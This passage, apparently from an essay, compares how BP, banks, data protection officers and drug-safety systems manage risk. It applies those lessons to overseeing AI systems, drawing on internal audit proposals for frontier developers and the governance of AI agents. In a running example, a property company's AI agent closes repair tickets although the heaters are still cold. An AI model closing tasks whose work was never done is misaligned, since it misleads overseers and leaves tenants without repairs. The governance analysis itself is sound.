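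BP's later record is mixed. In April 2010, the month the new standard came out, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. Managers from BP and the rig's owner were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious personal injury. The Baker Panel had examined only BP's five American refineries, and evidently not everyone who drilled wells had learned from it. BP then created a central safety and operational risk function that reported to the chief executive, placed its own staff inside operating units and could intervene in the units' work. In 2022 a fire killed two workers at the Toledo refinery, one of the five the panel had reviewed.

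The only recommendation still open is that OSHA require companies to review the safety effects of budget cuts, reorganizations and staffing changes, as they already must for equipment changes. The board found that BP had cut budgets and staff at Texas City without such a review. OSHA has not adopted the requirement, so an American refinery can still weaken its safety department without having to assess the danger.

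### Model risk in banks

Banks use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan, to value investments and to estimate their own losses. Model risk is the danger that a model is wrong or that people use it for something it doesn't suit. American supervisors had long asked banks to check their models, but the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, turned these checks into a much broader system. The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks. Under the guidance, a bank should:

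1. keep a list of every model it uses, is developing or has recently retired, with its purpose, its limits and the people responsible for it
2. have people with no stake in the result test each model, normally before anyone uses it
3. compare the model's predictions with what happens, and review it at least once a year
4. give control staff the authority to restrict a model, and reject one whose flaws are too severe to fix.

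The supervisors called the principle behind this "effective challenge". They thought a challenger needed the right incentives, technical competence and enough influence to get a model changed. An organization chart can't prove that influence, but they suggested a good way to check for it, which was to look for cases where the bank had changed a model because of a reviewer's findings.

The guidance also covered a problem that the property company's reviews missed. Models that share an assumption or a data source can all fail together, so supervisors wanted banks to consider their total model risk as well as the risk from each model. But the supervisors were mostly concerned with harm to the bank, such as financial loss, bad decisions or damage to its reputation. A credit model that wrongly turns down thousands of good borrowers might cost the bank little, and the guidance gave the bank no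 particular reason to count the borrowers' losses.

A separate review function did not prevent JPMorgan from losing about $6 billion on a large trading portfolio in London in 2012. In January that year, the bank's independent model reviewers, who had the power to reject the model, approved a new way of measuring the portfolio's risk, and the estimated risk fell by about half. The bank's own investigation later found that staff had been copying data between spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved its result.

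The losses that model reviewers have prevented are very hard to estimate, and no one has published a count. The strongest evidence for SR 11-7 is that it lasted fifteen years and large banks built whole departments around it. The three federal banking agencies replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps much of the method but is looser on several of the points that made model risk a separate category.

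| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| The harm | Adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| The list of models | Banks should keep one for the whole firm | Keeping one is "common industry practice" |
| Independence | Reviewers should generally have no part in building or using the model | Reviewers need enough independence to be objective, and the quality of a review doesn't depend on the organization chart |
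| Authority | Control staff should be able to restrict a model | Reviewers need the standing to bring about changes |
| Generative AI and AI agents | No specific exclusion | Outside its scope |

The agencies add that a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from the new guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. There is a reasonable case for this approach, since a small bank with a few simple models gains little from an annual review by a separate team, and a reviewer with a separate boss can still do poor work, as JPMorgan found. But the reviewer's separate reporting line was also what a supervisor could check most easily.

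The agencies left generative AI and AI agents out of the guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, says the agencies plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for the systems the guidance had excluded. Following an executive order, the framework calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), a term that here includes ordinary AI products. Examiners "should not treat SI as a separate and distinct risk category", and banks don't have to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. As with climate risk, the supervisor wants banks to find AI risk within their existing categories.

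The framework nevertheless gives examiners good questions about what is new. It covers sixteen subjects, starting with what an agent is allowed to do, and suggests ranking systems by their possible consequences, their freedom to act and how closely people watch them. A simple agent that can make payments may therefore need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. An examiner who took this approach at the property company would look closely at an agent that can close repair tickets. However, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. Banks therefore have no new duty to have good answers to an examiner's questions.

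### Data protection officers

Germany has required many companies to appoint data protection officers since the 1970s. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, extended the requirement to public bodies across the EU and to companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale.

The regulation protects the officer's independence. The company may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalize the officer for doing it. The officer must report directly to the highest level of management and cannot have other duties that create a conflict of interest. The company must ask for the officer's advice when it assesses a risky use of data, but it does not have to follow it. Only the data protection authority, a public regulator, can order the company to stop.

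A 2023 survey by data protection authorities across Europe gives direct evidence of how far this independence holds. It drew more than 17,000 replies from data protection officers and their employers. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates these authorities, reported in January 2024 that most officers said they had the skills they needed and received no instructions on how to do their work. But the authorities also found that some officers lacked time and staff, had conflicting duties or did not report to top management. The results may be too favorable, because respondents were answering a regulator that could fine their organization.

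Regulators have fined companies for some of these conflicts. In 2020 Belgium's authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran compliance, risk management and audit. In 2022 Berlin's authority fined a retail group's subsidiary €525,000 because its officer also managed two companies whose use of data he was supposed to monitor. In 2023 the EU's highest court confirmed that an officer may not have other duties that involve deciding why and how the company uses personal data.

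This matters for AI because many companies have given AI governance to their privacy teams. The two jobs fit together well if a data protection officer only advises on an AI system. But if the company also lets her decide which data the system uses and for what purpose, she will be monitoring her own decisions, which could undermine one of the company's few legally protected positions.

### Drug safety

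A clinical trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that harms one patient in 10,000. Drug companies once relied mainly on testing before sale, and often did little of it. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for nausea, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children before companies withdrew it in 1961 and 1962. Governments then set up systems to collect reports of harm from drugs already on the market.

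EU law now requires every company licensed to sell a medicine to have a qualified person responsible for this monitoring, called pharmacovigilance. That person must live and work in the EU, oversee the company's whole monitoring system and have enough authority to influence how well it works. Companies have 15 days to report a suspected serious reaction, even without proof that the drug caused it.

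This rule allows staff to look for harms that nobody predicted. One common method compares the share of reports that mention a particular reaction:

reporting ratio = (share of this drug's reports that mention the reaction) ÷ (share of other drugs' reports that mention it)

Suppose 30 of 1,000 reports about a drug mention liver failure, compared with 500 of 100,000 reports about other drugs. The shares are 3 percent and 0.5 percent, so the ratio is 6. Staff often investigate when the ratio is at least 2, provided there are several cases and chance is an unlikely explanation. The ratio helps the company decide what to investigate, but it doesn't give the probability that a patient will be harmed, because nobody knows how many reactions go unreported. A collection of reports about AI agents could be used similarly if many companies recorded odd behavior before they knew its cause.

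The system's results are less impressive than its design. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) examined 462 medicines withdrawn in at least one country between 1953 and 2013 because of side effects. The median time from the first report of the reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and it did not consistently get shorter. Some of that delay was probably justified, since early reports are often false alarms and a withdrawal also hurts patients who need the drug. The figure is also worldwide, so it does not test the European requirement.

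A qualified person can miss reports that reach another part of the company, as happened at Roche, a Swiss drug company. In 2012 the European Medicines Agency announced that Roche had failed to assess about 80,000 reports collected through a support program for American patients. Roche had a drug safety department throughout, but another part of the company was talking to these patients. The reports included 15,161 deaths, though many of the patients were seriously ill and the drugs may not have caused the deaths. The agency later found no reason to change its view of the medicines' safety.

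### An ice cream company with no food safety committee

None of these structures works well if the board never hears about the risk. Blue Bell, a Texas company that made only ice cream, had a listeria outbreak in early 2015 that killed three people. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, the company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A stockholder sued the directors for failing to oversee food safety.

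A lower court dismissed the claim because Blue Bell did have some safety procedures, and the stockholder seemed to be complaining only that they had failed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) reversed that decision for the Delaware Supreme Court. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular process for hearing about it from managers and no schedule for discussing it. Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* adds that the minutes contained no discussion of repeated positive tests for listeria. Blue Bell argued that it had followed federal food safety rules. According to a summary on JD Supra, the court held that nominal compliance with those rules did not show that the board itself was monitoring food safety.

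The ruling applies to any "compliance issue intrinsically critical to the company's business operation", as quoted in Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission Critical Subjects*. It gives boards a strong reason to put a central danger on their agenda. AI safety is at least as central to a frontier developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker, and many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware.

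But this duty is limited. The court let the lawsuit proceed without finding the directors liable, and they later settled for $60 million. Directors owe the duty to the company and its stockholders, so the settlement money went to Blue Bell, not to the families of the people who died. The court also asked whether the board had made a good-faith effort to create a monitoring system, which is easier for directors to prove than the quality of the system. And Delaware judges are much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring legal duties than for misjudging business risks. Laws such as California's SB 53 therefore matter even when their penalties are small, because they turn a danger that directors could call a business risk into a compliance issue.

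### Which marks recur

| Mark | Process safety | Model risk (2011) | Personal data | Drug safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own definition | Yes | Yes | Yes, in law | Yes, in law |
| Its own measure | Yes, from 2010 | Yes, predictions against results | Weak, mostly written assessments | Yes, reports of suspected harm |
| A named owner | BP had no senior one in refining before 2005 | Yes, for each model | The company owns the risk and the officer monitors it | Yes, the qualified person |
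| An independent reporting line | At BP, from 2010 | Yes, for reviewers | Yes, protected by law | Partly: the law requires authority, not a particular boss |
| Authority to delay or stop work | At BP, from 2010 | Yes, for control staff | Only the regulator | Mainly the regulator |

All four risks have their own definition, which came largely from outside the companies, and three have a good measure. Specialists did more to develop the measures. The Chemical Safety Board could tell refiners that they needed indicators, but engineers had to work out what to count, which took five years.

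Authority to stop work is the least consistent mark. Banks gave it to their own staff, at supervisors' urging, and a bad model can cost a bank billions. BP gave it to a central safety function after Deepwater Horizon, which eventually cost the company more than $60 billion. Where the harm falls mostly on patients or on people whose data is in a database, the power to stop work belongs mainly to a public authority. These four cases are consistent with companies granting a veto mainly over risks to themselves, though they are too few to establish a rule. Most of the damage from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, as it does with a dangerous drug.

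A law can require a company to appoint an officer and forbid it to fire her, but it can't make engineers tell her about a problem. Outside support can also weaken. Since the 2026 changes to bank guidance, executives at large banks have more say over whether to keep their independent reviewers.

### Risks that don't have a name yet

Each of the four structures deals with a danger that somebody had already named. *The Risks You Can't Foresee* (2020), by Robert Kaplan, Herman Leonard and Anette Mikes, deals with the stage before a danger has been named. It describes three sources of novel risk: an event that nobody in the company has imagined or experienced, several ordinary failures that combine, and something familiar that happens extremely fast and on an enormous scale. Ordinary risk management can make matters worse in these cases, because managers with a full risk register may believe they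 have covered everything.

One recommendation is that companies look for anomalies and make them easy to report. Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's high-voltage network, gave its employees a phone app for reporting hazards and faults. Someone then has to decide what the reports mean, and if the problem is serious, a small team with authority has to act before it has all the facts.

A fire that lasted about ten minutes at a Philips factory in New Mexico in March 2000 shows how much this can be worth. The factory made chips for the phone companies Nokia and Ericsson, and Philips expected a delay of about a week. Nokia's staff monitored the delay closely anyway and quickly arranged other supplies when it grew. Ericsson reacted much later and lost about $400 million in sales. Examples like this are persuasive partly because we know how they ended. For every fire that stopped production for months,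 there may be many delays that did last only a week, and a company that investigated all of them would spend a lot of money for nothing.

An anomaly report would have helped the property company more than another department. A clerk could have written "this ticket was closed but the heater is still cold" and sent it to someone outside maintenance, without having to decide whether the problem was privacy, security or something new.

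### Risk officers and their influence

Mikes had earlier studied the people who might receive such reports. *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (2011) draws on detailed case studies of two banks and 53 interviews at five others. Some risk departments were enthusiastic about measurement and concentrated on what they could model. Others were skeptical of numbers and tried to give top managers scenarios and expert opinions about emerging problems.

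Risk officers who stick to measurement have a clear area of expertise and find it easier to stay independent, but they may have nothing to say about a danger they can't quantify. Those who discuss strategy with executives can raise such dangers early, but they find it harder to oppose the executives because they depend more on those relationships. So appointing a chief risk officer does not guarantee that anyone will look at a novel risk.

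*Managing Risks* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2012) describes how two organizations structured their risk management. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a review board of independent experts challenged engineers about the risks of space missions. At JPMorgan's private bank, risk managers worked alongside the investment staff every day. Working that closely gives risk managers far better information, but they may start to see the business as their colleagues do. The laboratory's reviewers were less exposed to that influence, but they depended on what the engineers told them.

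### Three lines and internal audit at AI developers

In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that frontier developers adopt the three lines model, with their research and product teams as the first line. He expects this to reveal gaps between teams, make existing safeguards more effective and give directors better information.

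The three lines model would have been useful in the Hugging Face case. A second team could have asked how often OpenAI had misjudged which work was most dangerous, and an auditor could have sampled AI models that nobody was monitoring. But it has a poor record of preventing disasters. Many large banks used a version of it before the 2008 financial crisis, and Schuett acknowledges there is little direct evidence of how well it works.

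His *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) makes the narrower proposal of an internal audit team, which could find risk practices that exist on paper but don't work, tell the board how much risk the company is really taking and receive reports from whistleblowers. By repeating a sample of tests, an auditor could find lapses like Anthropic's in its first year, when some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

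Schuett acknowledges that audits slow work down, that senior managers may gain control of the auditors, and that auditors who don't understand the technology will miss the important failures. Lack of expertise is especially serious at a frontier developer, where the people best able to judge a test may be the ones who designed it. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the expertise that internal auditors may lack. Internal auditors would add a permanent duty to the board and access to matters such as budgets and executive decisions, which model evaluators may never see. Neither group could stop a training run, so the proposal would improve information about risks more than the authority to act on it.

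### The case against separation

The most common objection to a separate team is that it becomes isolated. Equifax's security chief was independent of IT but could not tell whether IT staff had carried out her orders. Similarly, the people at Roche who understood side effects did not see reports that another part of the company was collecting. Moving a risk into its own department can also give everyone else an excuse to ignore it. If the property company appointed a head of AI safety, the maintenance manager might stop asking whether the agent's repairs had happened.

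One way to keep a new risk separate is BP's 2010 arrangement, in which safety staff worked inside the operating units but reported to a separate boss. A company can also leave the work with its existing departments and separate only the decision. At the property company, those departments could carry on with their reviews while one person outside maintenance looked for what they had left out and had the power to delay the launch. That would cost much less than a new department.

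A more practical complaint is that a separate AI review duplicates work. Privacy, security and legal staff already ask about many of the same facts, and a fourth questionnaire could make all of them less careful. The Baker Panel found a similar problem at BP, where head office had sent its refineries so many well-meant initiatives that they overloaded staff and may have made the plants less safe. Shared forms, such as the privacy assessments to which companies have added questions about AI, solve part of the problem. Each reviewer should still give a separate conclusion, because a single approval could hide one reviewer's serious doubts.

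An independent reviewer can prevent more harm than she costs and still lose money for the company that employs her. Suppose she costs $200,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $50 million accident by half a percentage point. She prevents $250,000 of expected harm a year, so her job is worth creating. But if the company would pay only a tenth of the damage, she saves it just $25,000 a year, and a finance director has a good reason to cut the post. Unless a law requires the post, keeping it then depends on the executives' principles.

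Bank supervisors raised the strongest objection to separate structures when they argued that the staff who make ordinary decisions should handle climate risk. This works if the existing department can change what it measures and has no strong reason to ignore the results. Neither condition held at BP's Texas City refinery, where managers were responsible for process safety along with everything else. Their budgets were tight, and BP judged them largely by a measure that could improve while the plant became more dangerous.

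### The structures nobody studies

These four cases are a biased sample because all the structures survived long enough to become well known. Companies rarely publish a report when they close a small safety office. Cutbacks to AI ethics teams and climate programs are easier to find than most because journalists or academics happened to be watching.

The bias can make a useless feature look important. Suppose 100 companies each create a separate office for a new risk, and 75 of those offices have an independent reporting line. After ten years, 15 of the 75 survive, and so do 5 of the other 25, so the survival rate is 20 percent in both groups. But a researcher who visits only the 20 survivors will find that three-quarters of them are independent and may conclude that independence helped them survive.

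Disasters create the opposite bias. Investigators spent years studying BP because its refinery exploded, but the Baker Panel said that BP was not the only company to use injury rates in this way. Other refiners may have used the same bad measure without an explosion, so the measure alone can't explain what happened at BP.

Researchers could avoid both problems by listing every office that companies set up in a given year and following all of them. The new guidance on model risk is a good opportunity to do something similar with banks. In April 2026, supervisors stopped tying the quality of a review to the organization chart. Large American banks had independent reviewers at the time, and some will probably now merge these teams into the business while others keep them separate. If researchers record each bank's arrangement now, they can later compare how often reviewers changed or rejected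 a model, including at banks whose separate teams no longer exist.
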